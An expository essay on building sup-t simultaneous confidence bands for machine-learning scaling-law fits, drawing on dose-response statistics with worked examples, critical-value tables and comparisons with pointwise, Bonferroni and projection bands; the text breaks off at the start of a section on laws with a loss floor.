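# Sup-t confidence bands for scaling-law curves: can an extrapolated trend be told from a flat or a different one?

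## What is a fitted scaling curve, and what would it mean to tell it from a flat one?

A scaling law is a formula for how a machine-learning model's performance changes with its size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training a set of small models, fitting a curve to the results and extending the curve to sizes that nobody has trained. A confidence band is a region around a fitted curve that shows how far sampling error could have moved it. A sup-t band should contain the whole true curve with a stated probability. Statisticians use it for dose-response curves, which relate the size of a dose to its effect. A sup-t band around a scaling law could help show whether the extended trend differs from a flat line, or from another trend, by more than the error in the fit.

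### Runs, loss and scaling ladders

A run is one complete training of one model, and it yields one final measurement. For language models the measurement is usually the loss, which is the model's average prediction error on held-out text (text not used in training). The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. A model that gave equal probability to each token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8.

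Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a standard language model, C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*) trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C was about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

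A laboratory can usually train only one model at the largest size, so it makes its design choices on smaller ones. A scaling ladder is a set of runs at increasing sizes, used to fit a scaling law. Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. One part of the experiment used nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a 500-fold range. The team then projected its fits to 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, about 190 times the largest of those nine budgets. Most ladders are far smaller. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Among the papers that reported how many data points they used for a fit, the number ranged from four to several hundred and was mostly below 50.

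### Two forms of the law

The simplest scaling law is a pure power law:

L = A·C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent a sets how fast loss falls as compute C grows. Taking logarithms gives log L = log A − a·log C, so the curve is a straight line with slope −a when both axes are logarithmic. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted this form to language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found an exponent of about 0.050 for compute, provided that the model's size suits the compute budget and data are plentiful. With that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent from any starting point, and halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

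No such line can continue forever. Text is not perfectly predictable, so even an ideal model would have some loss left. Kaplan and his co-authors saw no bend at the upper end of their data, but they wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually". Hoffmann's team put the flattening into the formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss floor, the loss of an ideal predictor of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, for a finite number of steps. A and B set the sizes of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call this form "arguably the most popular".

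The floor law has two inputs, but it reduces to one when a laboratory splits each compute budget between N and D in the best way. N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). If one substitutes these into the formula, both shrinking terms turn out to be proportional to the same power of C, and the law becomes

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a), with a = αβ/(α+β)

where A now stands for the combined coefficient. On log-log axes this curve bends toward the horizontal. Only the excess loss, L − E, follows a straight line there, and even that line has a limited range: Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe a power-law stretch between a plateau at small scale, where the model does no better than a best guess, and the floor at large scale.

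A pure power law and a floor law can give the same relative improvement over one range of compute and very different improvements beyond it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the floor law to 240 of Hoffmann's runs, reconstructed from a figure, and obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366, which makes the exponent for compute about 0.178. Over the 500-fold range of Hoffmann's nine budgets, the loss under this law falls from 3.03 to 2.22, or 27 percent. A pure power law with Kaplan's exponent also gives a 27 percent drop for a 500-fold increase, although the absolute losses of the two fits are not comparable because they come from different texts and models. For the next 500-fold increase, the pure power law gives another 27 percent and the floor law 12 percent. For the one after that, the pure power law again gives 27 percent and the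 floor law less than 5 percent.

### Standard errors, intervals and bands

Each scaling law is fitted to a limited number of noisy runs, so a second set of runs of the same design would give somewhat different coefficients. A coefficient's standard error estimates the typical size of this sampling error. Besiroglu's team calculated standard errors with the bootstrap. They drew 240 points at random from their 240 data points, allowing repeats, and refitted the law. They did this 4,000 times to see how much the coefficients varied. The standard error of α was 0.02, which is small compared with the estimate of 0.348. For B it was 1,293, more than half the estimate.

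A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of an estimate, if the errors follow a normal distribution. For α, that gives roughly 0.31 to 0.39. The 95 percent means that, over many repeated experiments, about 95 percent of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. Statisticians call this rate the coverage.

The fitted loss at each compute level also has a standard error, so one can draw a 95 percent interval at every level and join the ends to form a pointwise band. The band has 95 percent coverage at any single level, but it contains the whole true curve less often because it can miss at any of the levels. If a curve had eight points with independent errors, all eight intervals would be right together with probability 0.95^8, or about 66 percent. *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026), a paper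 on experiments that alternate between treatments over time, reports a similar result for eight-point effect curves, with 95 percent pointwise bands containing the whole curve only about 63 to 68 percent of the time.

A scaling curve is a milder case, because its errors at different compute levels all depend on the same two or three fitted numbers and so are far from independent. The pure power law, for example, is a straight line on log-log axes, with an intercept and a slope. The fitted line's error at each compute level can be measured in standard errors. If the errors are normal and the noise level is known, the square of the largest such error anywhere along the line follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom (the distribution of the sum of two squared, independent standard normal variables). That square stays below 1.96² with probability 1 − e^(−1.92), or about 85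 percent. A pointwise 95 percent band therefore misses some part of the true line about one time in seven, however many compute levels one inspects. With three fitted numbers, as in the floor law for compute, the same reasoning gives a joint coverage of at least 72 percent, as long as the curve responds almost linearly to small changes in its coefficients.

A simultaneous band corrects the shortfall by containing the whole curve over a stated range with the stated probability. The usual way to build one is to replace 1.96 with a larger critical value, which is the number of standard errors the band extends on each side of the fit. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller (2017), in *Simultaneous Confidence Bands*, place the pointwise band, the sup-t band and several others in one family whose members differ only in the critical value. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) likewise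 defines a simultaneous band as a set of scaled-up pointwise intervals.

All of these bands are for the curve, which is the average loss of runs of a given size. A single new run will land above or below that average even if the curve is exactly right, and a prediction band allows for this. If s is the standard error of the curve at some compute level and σ is the typical run-to-run noise, the error in predicting one new run has a typical size of √(s² + σ²). Adding runs to the ladder shrinks s but not σ, so a band for the curve can become very narrow while new runs scatter as widely as before.

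Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, warn against confusing the two. They point out that refitting a law to bootstrap samples shows the spread of the fit but leaves out both the noise of a new observation and any steady offset from a wrong formula. For new runs, they build a 90 percent band from past forecasting errors. They fit the law to the smaller runs in a ladder, predict the larger ones, record the errors and repeat with a higher cutoff. The quantiles of those errors set the band's width. This method, a form of conformal prediction, assumes that the next forecast will err in much the same way as the earlier ones.

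### Four different claims about a trend

Someone looking at a falling scaling curve may want to claim that the trend is not flat over the range of the runs, that it will not go flat beyond that range, that its exponent differs from another curve's, or that a new run has departed from the trend. People easily mistake one of these claims for another, but each needs its own evidence.

A trend is not flat over the observed range if the average loss differs between at least two of the compute levels where runs exist. A simultaneous band supports this claim when no horizontal line fits inside the band across that whole range. For language-model loss over a wide ladder of compute levels, the claim is seldom in doubt. Loss falls from 3.03 to 2.22 in the refitted law, and the error would have to be several tenths to hide that fall. The claim can be uncertain over a short ladder or with a noisier measurement.

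Any prediction of whether the trend will go flat at larger scale depends heavily on the formula, because there are no runs at those compute levels. A pure power law with a positive exponent keeps falling at the same relative rate forever, while a law with a positive floor must level off. A band around either curve inherits this behavior. On a synthetic ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two floor-law fits whose fitting errors were both within 1 percent of the best possible, but which disagreed by a factor of 74.6 about the compute needed to reach a certain loss, at 300 times the range of the data. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can be extrapolated and still be accurate. The claim that the trend will not go flat also needs a number, because under the floor law the loss is never exactly flat at any finite compute. It has to mean something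 like "the next tenfold increase in compute will lower the loss by at least 0.05".

Two fitted exponents both have errors, and both errors contribute to the uncertainty in their difference. If two independent ladders each gave an exponent with a standard error of 0.02, the difference would have a standard error of √(0.02² + 0.02²), about 0.028, and the exponents would have to be more than 0.055 apart for a 95 percent interval to exclude zero. The exponents are also comparable only if they come from the same form of law. Kaplan's 0.050 describes the whole loss, while the 0.178 from the refitted floor law describes only the part above the floor. The second exponent is more than three times the first, yet the two laws gave the same 27 percent fall in loss over Hoffmann's range. Two trends can also differ when their exponents are the same, because one curve can be lower than the other at every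 compute level.

The prediction band is the one needed to judge whether a new run has departed from the trend. A run that falls outside a band for the curve may still be ordinary, especially when a large ladder makes that band narrow. On average, one new run in twenty will fall outside even a correct 95 percent prediction band, so a laboratory that checks many runs should expect some false alarms.

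### What researchers have already published

Searches of the preprint literature in December 2026 found no sup-t band or other simultaneous band for a pretraining scaling law (a law for the main stage of training, on large amounts of general text). In related work, Zhao and Ren draw an approximate 90 percent band around a fit to synthetic runs. The band widens with distance from the data, but they take the floor and the power law as given and do not present the band as simultaneous. Mlodozeniec and Frei compute an envelope that contains the prediction of every fit within a chosen tolerance of the best one. The envelope shows how ambiguous a fit is but has no coverage probability. For benchmark scores, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives 95 percent prediction intervals and notes that earlier forecasts had been single numbers with no measure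 of uncertainty.

The nearest published work concerns tuning curves. A tuning curve plots the best validation score found so far against the number of hyperparameter settings tried, hyperparameters being choices such as the learning rate that a researcher makes before training. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, built the first valid confidence bands for such curves. The bands contain the entire curve with exactly the stated probability, even in small samples, whenever the scores have a continuous distribution. (Simultaneous bands also exist for test-time scaling curves, as in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026), which plot accuracy against the number of answers sampled from a finished model.)

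The construction does not carry over to scaling laws because it relies on a feature of random search: a single distribution determines the whole tuning curve. If F(y) is the probability that one randomly chosen setting scores y or less, then the best of k settings scores y or less with probability F(y)^k, so a band for F directly gives a band for the curve. In a scaling law, only the fitted formula links the loss at 10^24 FLOP to the losses at 10^20 and 10^21. A sup-t band for a scaling law therefore requires three separate parts: the law itself, a standard error for the fitted loss at each compute level, and a critical value from the statistical theory of simultaneous bands.

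## How does a sup-t band work, and how is it used for dose-response curves?

A sup-t band extends the same number of standard errors, c, above and below the fitted curve at every point. Write f(x) for the true curve at the point x, f̂(x) for the fitted curve and s(x) for the standard error of the fitted value. The band is

f̂(x) ± c·s(x)

The error of the fit at x, measured in standard errors, is the t-statistic t(x) = (f̂(x) − f(x))/s(x). The true curve lies outside the band wherever |t(x)| exceeds c, so the band contains the whole curve exactly when the largest |t(x)| is no more than c. For 95 percent coverage, c must be the 95 percent quantile of that largest value, the level it stays below in 95 percent of repeated experiments. "Sup" is short for supremum, the largest value that a quantity reaches or approaches.

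Researchers can't calculate the largest t-statistic in a real experiment because they don't know f(x). But they can estimate its distribution, because in large samples it depends only on how the errors at different points vary together, which they can estimate from the data.

### Finding the critical value

A hypothetical drug trial tests five doses, each ten times the one before, on eight animals per dose. Responses at each dose have a standard deviation of 10. The researchers number the doses x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which puts them on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line, a + bx. The standard errors are 10/√40, or 1.58, for a and 10/√80, or 1.12, for b. The estimates of a and b are uncorrelated.

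Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller give a plug-in algorithm for c, so called because it uses an estimated covariance matrix in place of the unknown true one. It has five steps:

1. Choose a grid of points and work out how much the curve moves at each point when each coefficient changes slightly. These derivatives form the Jacobian matrix J, with one row per point and one column per coefficient. For the line, the row at x is (1, x).
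2. Combine J with Ω, the estimated covariance matrix of the coefficients, to get Σ = JΩJᵀ, the covariance matrix of the fitted values. The square roots of its diagonal entries are the standard errors. For the line they are 1.58 at the middle dose and 2.74 at either end.
3. Draw a set of random errors, one for each point, from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ.
4. Divide each error by the standard error at that point and record the largest absolute value.
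5. Repeat the draw many times and take the 95 percent quantile of the recorded values as c.

Zivich, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons*, suggest using a large number of draws, such as 10,000. For the line, with a fine grid between the lowest and highest doses, c is about 2.40. The band is the fitted line ±3.8 at the middle dose and ±6.6 at the ends, compared with ±3.1 and ±5.4 for the pointwise band.

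A straight line is linear in its coefficients, so J does not depend on their values. Most dose-response curves are nonlinear in their coefficients, so J holds the derivatives at the fitted values. The calculation then treats the curve as linear over the range of likely errors in the coefficients, an approximation called the delta method.

The bootstrap version needs neither derivatives nor a formula for Ω. The researcher refits the curve to thousands of resampled data sets. At each point, the band leaves out the same fraction ζ of the refitted curves at the top and at the bottom. With ζ at 2.5 percent, this is a pointwise band, and fewer than 95 percent of the curves stay inside it along their whole length. The researcher lowers ζ until at least 95 percent do. For the straight line, ζ would be about 0.8 percent, so 1,000 refits would leave only eight curves beyond each limit at each point,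 too few to estimate the limit precisely. The band need not be symmetric around the fitted curve.

The same procedure works with draws from a Bayesian posterior distribution (the probability distribution of the coefficients given the data). The plug-in, bootstrap and Bayesian bands become equivalent in large samples but can differ in small ones. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller simulated economic time series and found that all versions had satisfactory coverage when the effects of a shock faded moderately fast, but only the Bayesian band performed adequately when the effects were very persistent.

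### Why the critical value stays small

Other simultaneous bands have the same form and differ only in c. A Bonferroni band divides the 5 percent chance of error equally among the k grid points, which gives at least 95 percent coverage however the errors depend on one another. A Šidák band uses the c that would give exactly 95 percent coverage if the k errors were independent. At each point, a projection band runs from the lowest to the highest value allowed by a joint confidence region for the p coefficients. Its c is the square root of the 95 percent quantile of a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. In linear regression this is the Scheffé band.

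For the straight line in the drug trial, the values at 95 percent are:

| Band | 10 points | 50 points | 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Sup-t | 2.39 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Projection (Scheffé) | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Šidák | 2.80 | 3.28 | 4.05 |
| Bonferroni | 2.81 | 3.29 | 4.06 |

The number of grid points is an arbitrary choice made for drawing the curve. It changes the Šidák and Bonferroni bands considerably but hardly affects the sup-t band, because neighbouring points have nearly the same error. In the drug trial, the line's errors at adjacent doses have correlations between 0.82 and 0.94. If the line is two standard errors too high at one dose, it is almost certainly too high at the next. Adding a point between the two doses therefore barely increases the chance of a miss, and the simulation in the plug-in algorithm accounts for this.

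Zivich and colleagues showed this with data from a randomised trial of HIV drugs with 1,571 participants. They fitted a flexible curve for how the effect of taking two drugs rather than one varied with participants' starting immune-cell count. The sup-t value was about 2.80 whether they used 50 grid points or 1,000, while the Bonferroni value rose from 3.29 to 4.06. They recommend sup-t bands for dose-response curves and other functions.

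How much narrower a sup-t band is than a Bonferroni band depends on the correlations and the confidence level. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller estimated how US industrial production responds to a surprise tightening of monetary policy, from the month of the shock to 36 months later. Their sup-t band was about 35 percent narrower than the Bonferroni band. It excluded zero in every month from 13 to 36, whereas the Bonferroni band included zero throughout, so they could reject a flat line at zero only with the sup-t band. However, these were 68 percent bands, which is a lax standard. Their second application compared five regressions of the effect of a colony's independence on its trade with the former ruling country, and the 90 percent sup-t band was 15 percent narrower than the Bonferroni band. In their simulations, sup-t bands were narrower by 20 to 25 percent at the 68 percent level and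 by 10 to 20 percent at the 90 percent level, so the reduction at the 95 percent level is probably well below 35 percent.

When the errors at different points on a curve are only weakly correlated, a sup-t band is barely narrower than a Bonferroni band. In *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks*, the curves had nine points, one for the immediate effect of a treatment and one for each of eight later periods. Each point had its own coefficient, and its error was correlated at most with those of its immediate neighbours. Pointwise 95 percent bands covered the whole curve only 63 to 68 percent of the time. Sup-t critical values of 2.74 to 2.77 restored the coverage to 95 percent, but the Bonferroni value for nine points is also 2.77.

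A scaling law, by contrast, has only two to five coefficients for the whole curve. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller found that, at the usual confidence levels, a projection band can be narrower than a Šidák band only if the curve has thousands of points or the model has fewer than ten coefficients. Scaling laws meet the second condition, so the simple projection value is the natural alternative for them, and a sup-t band may be only slightly narrower. For the straight line, the sup-t value of 2.40 is 2 percent smaller than the projection value of 2.45.

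### In what sense the band is optimal

The sup-t band is by definition the narrowest band of the form f̂(x) ± c·s(x) that has the stated coverage, because a band with a smaller c would miss the true curve too often. A band of another shape could still be better, for instance one that is narrower at high doses and wider at low ones.

Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller compared the sup-t band with these other shapes by how well each serves different readers. The best band for a reader who cares about only one dose extends 1.96 standard errors on each side at that dose and is infinitely wide everywhere else. They define a reader's regret as the loss from the reported band divided by the smallest loss that any valid band could give that reader. In the drug trial, the sup-t band gives a single-dose reader a regret of 2.40/1.96, or 1.22, whichever dose it is, and no other reader has a larger regret.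 Any other band with 95 percent coverage must be wider than the sup-t band at some dose, so a reader who cares only about that dose would have a regret above 1.22. The sup-t band is therefore the only one that minimizes the largest regret.

The proof covers normally distributed estimates with a known covariance, and bands that move up and down with the estimates without changing width. It also assumes that a reader's loss doubles when every interval doubles in width. The result makes the sup-t band a good default when readers' interests are unknown. A laboratory that cares about the average loss at one compute level chosen in advance needs only the pointwise interval at that level.

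### From trend lines to dose-response curves

Holbrook Working and Harold Hotelling published the first simultaneous band for a regression line in 1929, in a paper on the interpretation of trends. Their band was already an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, as LibreTexts' *The Working Hotelling Bands* explains. The correct multiplier is √(2F), where F is the 95 percent quantile of the F distribution with 2 and n − 2 degrees of freedom (LibreTexts mistakenly prints F itself). With 20 observations the multiplier is 2.67. It falls toward 2.45, the projection value for two coefficients, as more observations make the estimate of the noise level more precise.

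The Working-Hotelling band covers the whole infinite line. Over a limited range a smaller c is enough, and ten years later Hotelling found a geometric way to calculate it. Johansen and Johnstone (1985), in *Some Uses of Spherical Geometry in Simultaneous Inference and Data Analysis*, show how he reduced such probabilities to the volume of a tube around a curve on a sphere, and they use the method for confidence and prediction bands in curved regressions. Each point of the fitted curve corresponds to a point on the sphere, and two points lie close together when their errors are highly correlated. As x moves through its range, the point on the sphere traces a path of length κ. If the noise level is known, c is approximately the solution of

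(κ/π)·e^(−c²/2) + 2·(1 − Φ(c)) = 0.05

where Φ(c) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below c. With κ = 0, all the errors are perfectly correlated and c is 1.96. For a straight line, κ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between the errors at the two ends. In the drug trial that correlation is −1/3, so κ is 1.91 and c is again 2.40. A finer grid leaves κ unchanged because it only puts more points on the same path.

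*Confidence bands for growth and response curves*, by Sun, Raz and Faraway, covers curves common in biology and medicine. Gsteiger, Bretz and Liu (2011) then described bands for nonlinear regression in studies of how drugs move through the body, taking the critical value c from either the chi-squared distribution or simulated normal draws.

Cardner (2015), in *Curve Fitting with Confidence for Preclinical Dose–Response Data*, reports that with five doses and between 10 and 50 observations, the simulated 95 percent bands covered the true curve only 89 to 93 percent of the time. The chi-squared bands tended to cover it more than 95 percent of the time once there were more than 25 observations. The shortfall is likely because normal draws treat the estimated noise level as exact, unlike the F distribution in the 1929 band. These results matter for scaling ladders, many of which are no larger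 than these experiments.

### Testing whether a drug works with a band

Cardner's University of Gothenburg thesis compares a confidence band with the standard way of testing whether a drug has an effect in animals. The standard analysis begins with analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether the average response differs between any of the dose groups. Dunnett's test then compares each dose with the control group, which receives the carrier substance without the drug, and keeps the chance of one or more false alarms at 5 percent. Neither test uses the order of the doses or the distances between them.

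The band method begins with a fitted curve, usually the Emax model:

f(x) = E0 + Emax·x/(ED50 + x)

E0 is the response without the drug, Emax is the largest possible effect, and ED50 is the dose that gives half of it. Cardner subtracts the control group's average from the curve and adds the variance of that average to the variance of the fit. Cardner then puts a 95 percent simultaneous band around the difference and counts a dose as active if the band excludes zero at that dose. Because the band holds for all doses together, Cardner can also assess doses between those the animals received and find the smallest active dose.

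Cardner first applied both methods to six data sets, with two responses for each of three compounds. The methods agreed on every dose given. For one response to the first compound, Dunnett's test found effects at doses of 10 and 100 but not at 8 or below, and the band put the lowest active dose at about 9.

Cardner simulated 1,000 trials for each number of groups from three to ten, counting the control as a group. Each trial had 40 subjects divided as evenly as possible among the groups, doses evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and noise with a standard deviation of one quarter of Emax. The band method classified a smaller share of doses as active than Dunnett's test when there were fewer than six groups, and a larger share when there were more than six. As the number of groups rises, Dunnett's test has fewer subjects in each group and more comparisons to correct for, while the curve still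 uses all 40 subjects and benefits from a wider spread of doses.

Cardner used the chi-squared value, which is 2.80 for the three coefficients of the Emax model, instead of a true sup-t value, because simulating c inside thousands of simulated trials would have taken too long. Sup-t bands would have been somewhat narrower, so at least as many doses would have counted as active. The method also treats the fitted curve and the control average as uncorrelated, although the control animals contribute to both.

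Cardner also simulated the effect of fitting the wrong formula, by generating data from a steeper or shallower S-shaped curve and fitting the ordinary Emax model to them. The share of doses declared active showed no systematic change. This is weak evidence that the band withstands misspecification. Every simulated drug had a real effect, so the simulations could not measure false alarms. The share of active doses also does not show whether the band contained the true curve, because a band can correctly indicate that a drug works at a certain dose while being badly wrong about the size of the effect.

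### What the band depends on

For their large-sample results, Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller set out the conditions that the coefficients and the curve have to satisfy. In terms of a fitted curve they are:

- The true curve belongs to the fitted family. Otherwise the band is a band for the best approximation within that family, and the true curve may lie outside it at any sample size.
- The curve changes smoothly as its coefficients change.
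- The estimated coefficients have approximately normal errors around their true values, and no true value lies at the edge of its permitted range. A loss floor of exactly zero would break this condition if the fitting procedure did not allow negative floors.
- The estimate of the coefficients' covariance matrix comes closer to the true matrix as the data accumulate.
- The fitted value has some sampling error at every point in the range, since the t-statistic divides by its standard error.

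All the conditions except the first concern the estimation method as much as the data, and in a small experiment they hold only roughly. According to Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller, the band's accuracy in that case depends on how well the estimated covariance matches the real one and how closely the largest t-statistic follows its normal-theory distribution.

Zivich and colleagues warn that the usual covariance matrix describes the error in the coefficients of one given formula and leaves out the error from trying several formulas and keeping the one that fits best. For example, Cardner selected the formula for the first compound's curve with Akaike's information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients, but the band is computed as if that formula had been fixed from the start.

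Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller state that their theory does not require independent observations, but it does require a covariance matrix that reflects whatever dependence exists. Their trade example uses 592,923 yearly records of 27,303 pairs of countries. They calculated the standard errors by pair because records of the same pair in different years are related. If researchers use the formula for independent data on observations that share errors, s(x) is usually too small. The algorithm takes Ω as given, so the mistake carries over to the band.

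### Dose trials and scaling ladders

A dose trial is well suited to these conditions. The experimenter assigns subjects to doses at random, so any link between dose and the existing differences among subjects is due only to chance. Several subjects receive each dose, and the spread among them gives an estimate of the noise that does not depend on the fitted curve. In the hypothetical trial, with eight animals per dose, this estimate has 35 degrees of freedom, seven from each group. The researchers can also check the formula by testing whether the group averages depart from the curve by more than the noise would explain.

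A scaling ladder often has one run at each compute level. The laboratory then has to estimate the noise from how far the runs fall from the fitted curve, which also reflects any error in the formula. With nine runs and three coefficients, that estimate would have six degrees of freedom. The runs may also share a data set, a code base and one researcher's choice of settings. There is no equivalent of randomly assigning subjects to doses, which would separate the effect of compute from the effect of settings that change with size.

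In both kinds of experiment, adding levels makes it easier to check the model but makes the coefficient estimates less precise. If the Emax model is correct, the design that estimates its coefficients most precisely uses only three doses, two of them at the ends of the range. But three coefficients can fit three group averages almost regardless of the true shape, so such a trial could hardly reveal that the model was wrong. Cardner also reports earlier simulations in which optimal designs tolerated moderately wrong guesses about the coefficients but performed far worse when the formula was wrong.

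The largest difference is that Cardner uses the band only between zero and the highest dose given, while Hoffmann's team projected its fits to about 190 times the largest of its nine compute budgets. A sup-t band can be drawn that far out too. In the hypothetical drug trial, a dose 190 times the highest one tested is at x = 4.28, where the line has a standard error of 5.0. Even with the projection value of 2.45, the band there would be only ±12.3, less than twice its width at the highest dose tested. That width reflects only the errors in a and b. If the drug's effect levels off above the tested doses, as in the Emax model, the true response can fall far outside the band. Testing more animals at the original five doses would only narrow the band around the wrong line.

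## How would the band be built for a scaling curve?

The hypothetical drug trial becomes a scaling ladder if compute replaces the dose and the logarithm of the loss replaces the response. A pure power law is then a straight line, and its band is easy to work out by hand. The band for a law with a loss floor is harder to work out because the law stays curved on any choice of axes.

### Nine hypothetical runs

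Suppose a laboratory trains nine models, one at each compute level x = log10 C from 18 to 22 in steps of 0.5. It fits a straight line in x to ln L, the natural logarithm of the loss, and finds an exponent of 0.05, so the slope is −0.05·ln 10, or about −0.115, for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose also that the errors in ln L are independent and normal, with a known standard deviation of 0.01, or about 1 percent of the loss.

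The algebra is simplest if one measures x from the middle of the ladder and writes the line as m + b(x − 20). The estimate of m is the average of the nine values of ln L, so its variance is 0.01²/9. The estimate of b is the sum of (x − 20)·ln L over the nine runs, divided by the sum of (x − 20)², which is 15. Its variance is 0.01²/15. The two estimates are uncorrelated because the nine values of x − 20 add up to zero. The variance of the fitted line at x is therefore 0.01²/9 + (x − 20)²·0.01²/15, and the standard error is

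s(x) = 0.01·√(1/9 + (x − 20)²/15)

The first term comes from error in the height of the line and is the same everywhere. The second comes from error in the slope and grows with distance from the middle of the ladder. The standard error is 0.0033 at 10^20 FLOP, 0.0061 at 10^22 and 0.0109 at 10^24, which is a hundred times the compute of the largest run.

### The critical value as an angle

Let z1 be the error in m divided by its standard error, and let z2 be the same for b. They are independent standard normal variables, so each possible outcome of the experiment corresponds to a random point (z1, z2) in a plane. The t-statistic at x is

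t(x) = z1·cos φ + z2·sin φ, where tan φ = (3/√15)·(x − 20)

This is how far the random point lies from the origin along the direction φ. Each compute level has its own direction. The middle of the ladder, 10^20, is at 0°, where only the error in height matters. The ends of the ladder are at −57° and +57°. Beyond the ladder, 10^24 is at 72°, 10^26 is at 78°, and infinite compute would be at 90°, where only the error in slope matters.

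At a single compute level, the band contains the true line if the random point falls in the strip between two parallel lines, each perpendicular to that level's direction and at distance c from the origin. For the band to contain the true line over a range of compute levels, the point must fall inside every level's strip. If the range is the whole infinite line, the directions cover a full 180° and the strips overlap in a circle of radius c. The point falls outside that circle with probability e^(−c²/2), and setting this to 5% gives the projection value, c = 2.45.

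Over a finite range some directions are missing, so the common region is a circle with two pointed ends that stick out. This region is larger than the circle, and a smaller c is enough for 95 percent coverage. Tompsett (2016), in *Some Problems Relating To Simultaneous Confidence Bands*, calculates the probability of this spindle-shaped region exactly. The calculation is short because the random point's distance from the origin is independent of its angle, and all angles are equally likely. If the noise level is known and κ is the angle swept, in radians, c is the solution of

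(κ/π)·e^(−c²/2) + (2/π)·∫ e^(−c²/(2 sin² θ)) dθ = 0.05

where the integral runs from κ/2 to π/2. Hotelling's tube approximation starts the integral at zero instead, which makes c slightly too large (2.42 instead of 2.41 for the nine runs).

The table gives the 95 percent values for the nine-run ladder. The last column applies when the laboratory has to estimate the noise from the scatter of the runs around the line.

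| Range of the band | Angle swept | c, noise known | c, noise estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level (pointwise) | 0° | 1.96 | 2.36 |
| 10^18 to 10^22 | 114° | 2.41 | 3.02 |
| 10^18 to 10^24 | 129° | 2.43 | 3.05 |
| 10^18 to 10^26 | 135° | 2.43 | 3.06 |
| The whole line | 180° | 2.45 | 3.08 |

A range that sweeps a small angle needs a much smaller critical value. In a dose-response example with six dose groups, *Construction of Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Multiple Logistic Regression Models* (2016) reports an angle of 0.809 radians (46°) and a critical value of 2.206. Tompsett fits a line to blood fat content against age for 25 people. Restricting the band to ages 20 to 35 lowers the critical value from 2.616 for the whole line to 2.308.

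Such a restriction would help little with a scaling ladder. The runs already sweep 114°, and extending the band from 10^22 to 10^26 adds only 21°. At distant compute levels nearly all the error comes from the slope, so the errors there are almost perfectly correlated, with a correlation of 0.995 between 10^24 and 10^26.

### How wide the band is

With the noise known, the simultaneous band for the nine runs is at most 25 percent wider than the pointwise band (a multiplier of 2.45 against 1.96), no matter how far the laboratory extends it. The band is wide at large compute because s(x) more than triples between 10^20 and 10^24. At 10^24 the simultaneous band's half-width is 2.43 × 0.0109, or about 2.6 percent of the loss, against 2.1 percent for the pointwise band. At 10^26 it is 3.9 percent, against 3.1 percent for the pointwise band.

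Having to estimate the noise level widens the band about as much as requiring simultaneous coverage does. Nine runs and two coefficients leave seven degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, so the t and F distributions replace the normal. If the estimate were exactly 0.01, the half-width at 10^24 would be about 3.3 percent. But in 95 percent of experiments the estimate would fall anywhere from about half to one and a half times the true noise level, and the width of the band would vary in proportion. A laboratory could avoid much of this by measuring the noise separately, for instance by repeating a small run many times, as long as the noise is the same at every size.

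A laboratory that worries only about a disappointing result can use a one-sided band, which has an upper limit on the loss but no lower one. Pan, Piegorsch and West (2003), in *Exact One-Sided Simultaneous Confidence Bands via Uusipaikka's Method*, derive the critical value for this case from the same geometry. They apply it to mercury in the umbilical cord blood of twelve women in the Faroe Islands, because health officials care only about how high the concentration could be. For the nine runs, a one-sided band from 10^18 to 10^24 has a critical value of 2.16, and its upper limit at 10^24 is about 2.3 percent above the fitted line.

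The choice of compute levels also affects the band's width. Tompsett searched numerically for the designs that give the best 95 percent bands over a finite range. Under the two criteria in the thesis, D-optimal designs were best for certain sample sizes. For a straight line, a D-optimal design puts half the observations at each end. If the laboratory moved its runs so that four were at 10^18, one at 10^20 and four at 10^22, the standard error at 10^24 would fall by 28 percent. However, the ladder would use 2.7 times as much compute, because the largest runs use nearly all of it. It would also have only three distinct compute levels for checking that the line is straight.

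### Adding a loss floor

The law L = E + A·C^(−a) has three coefficients. The fitted loss at C responds to a small change in each of them at these rates:

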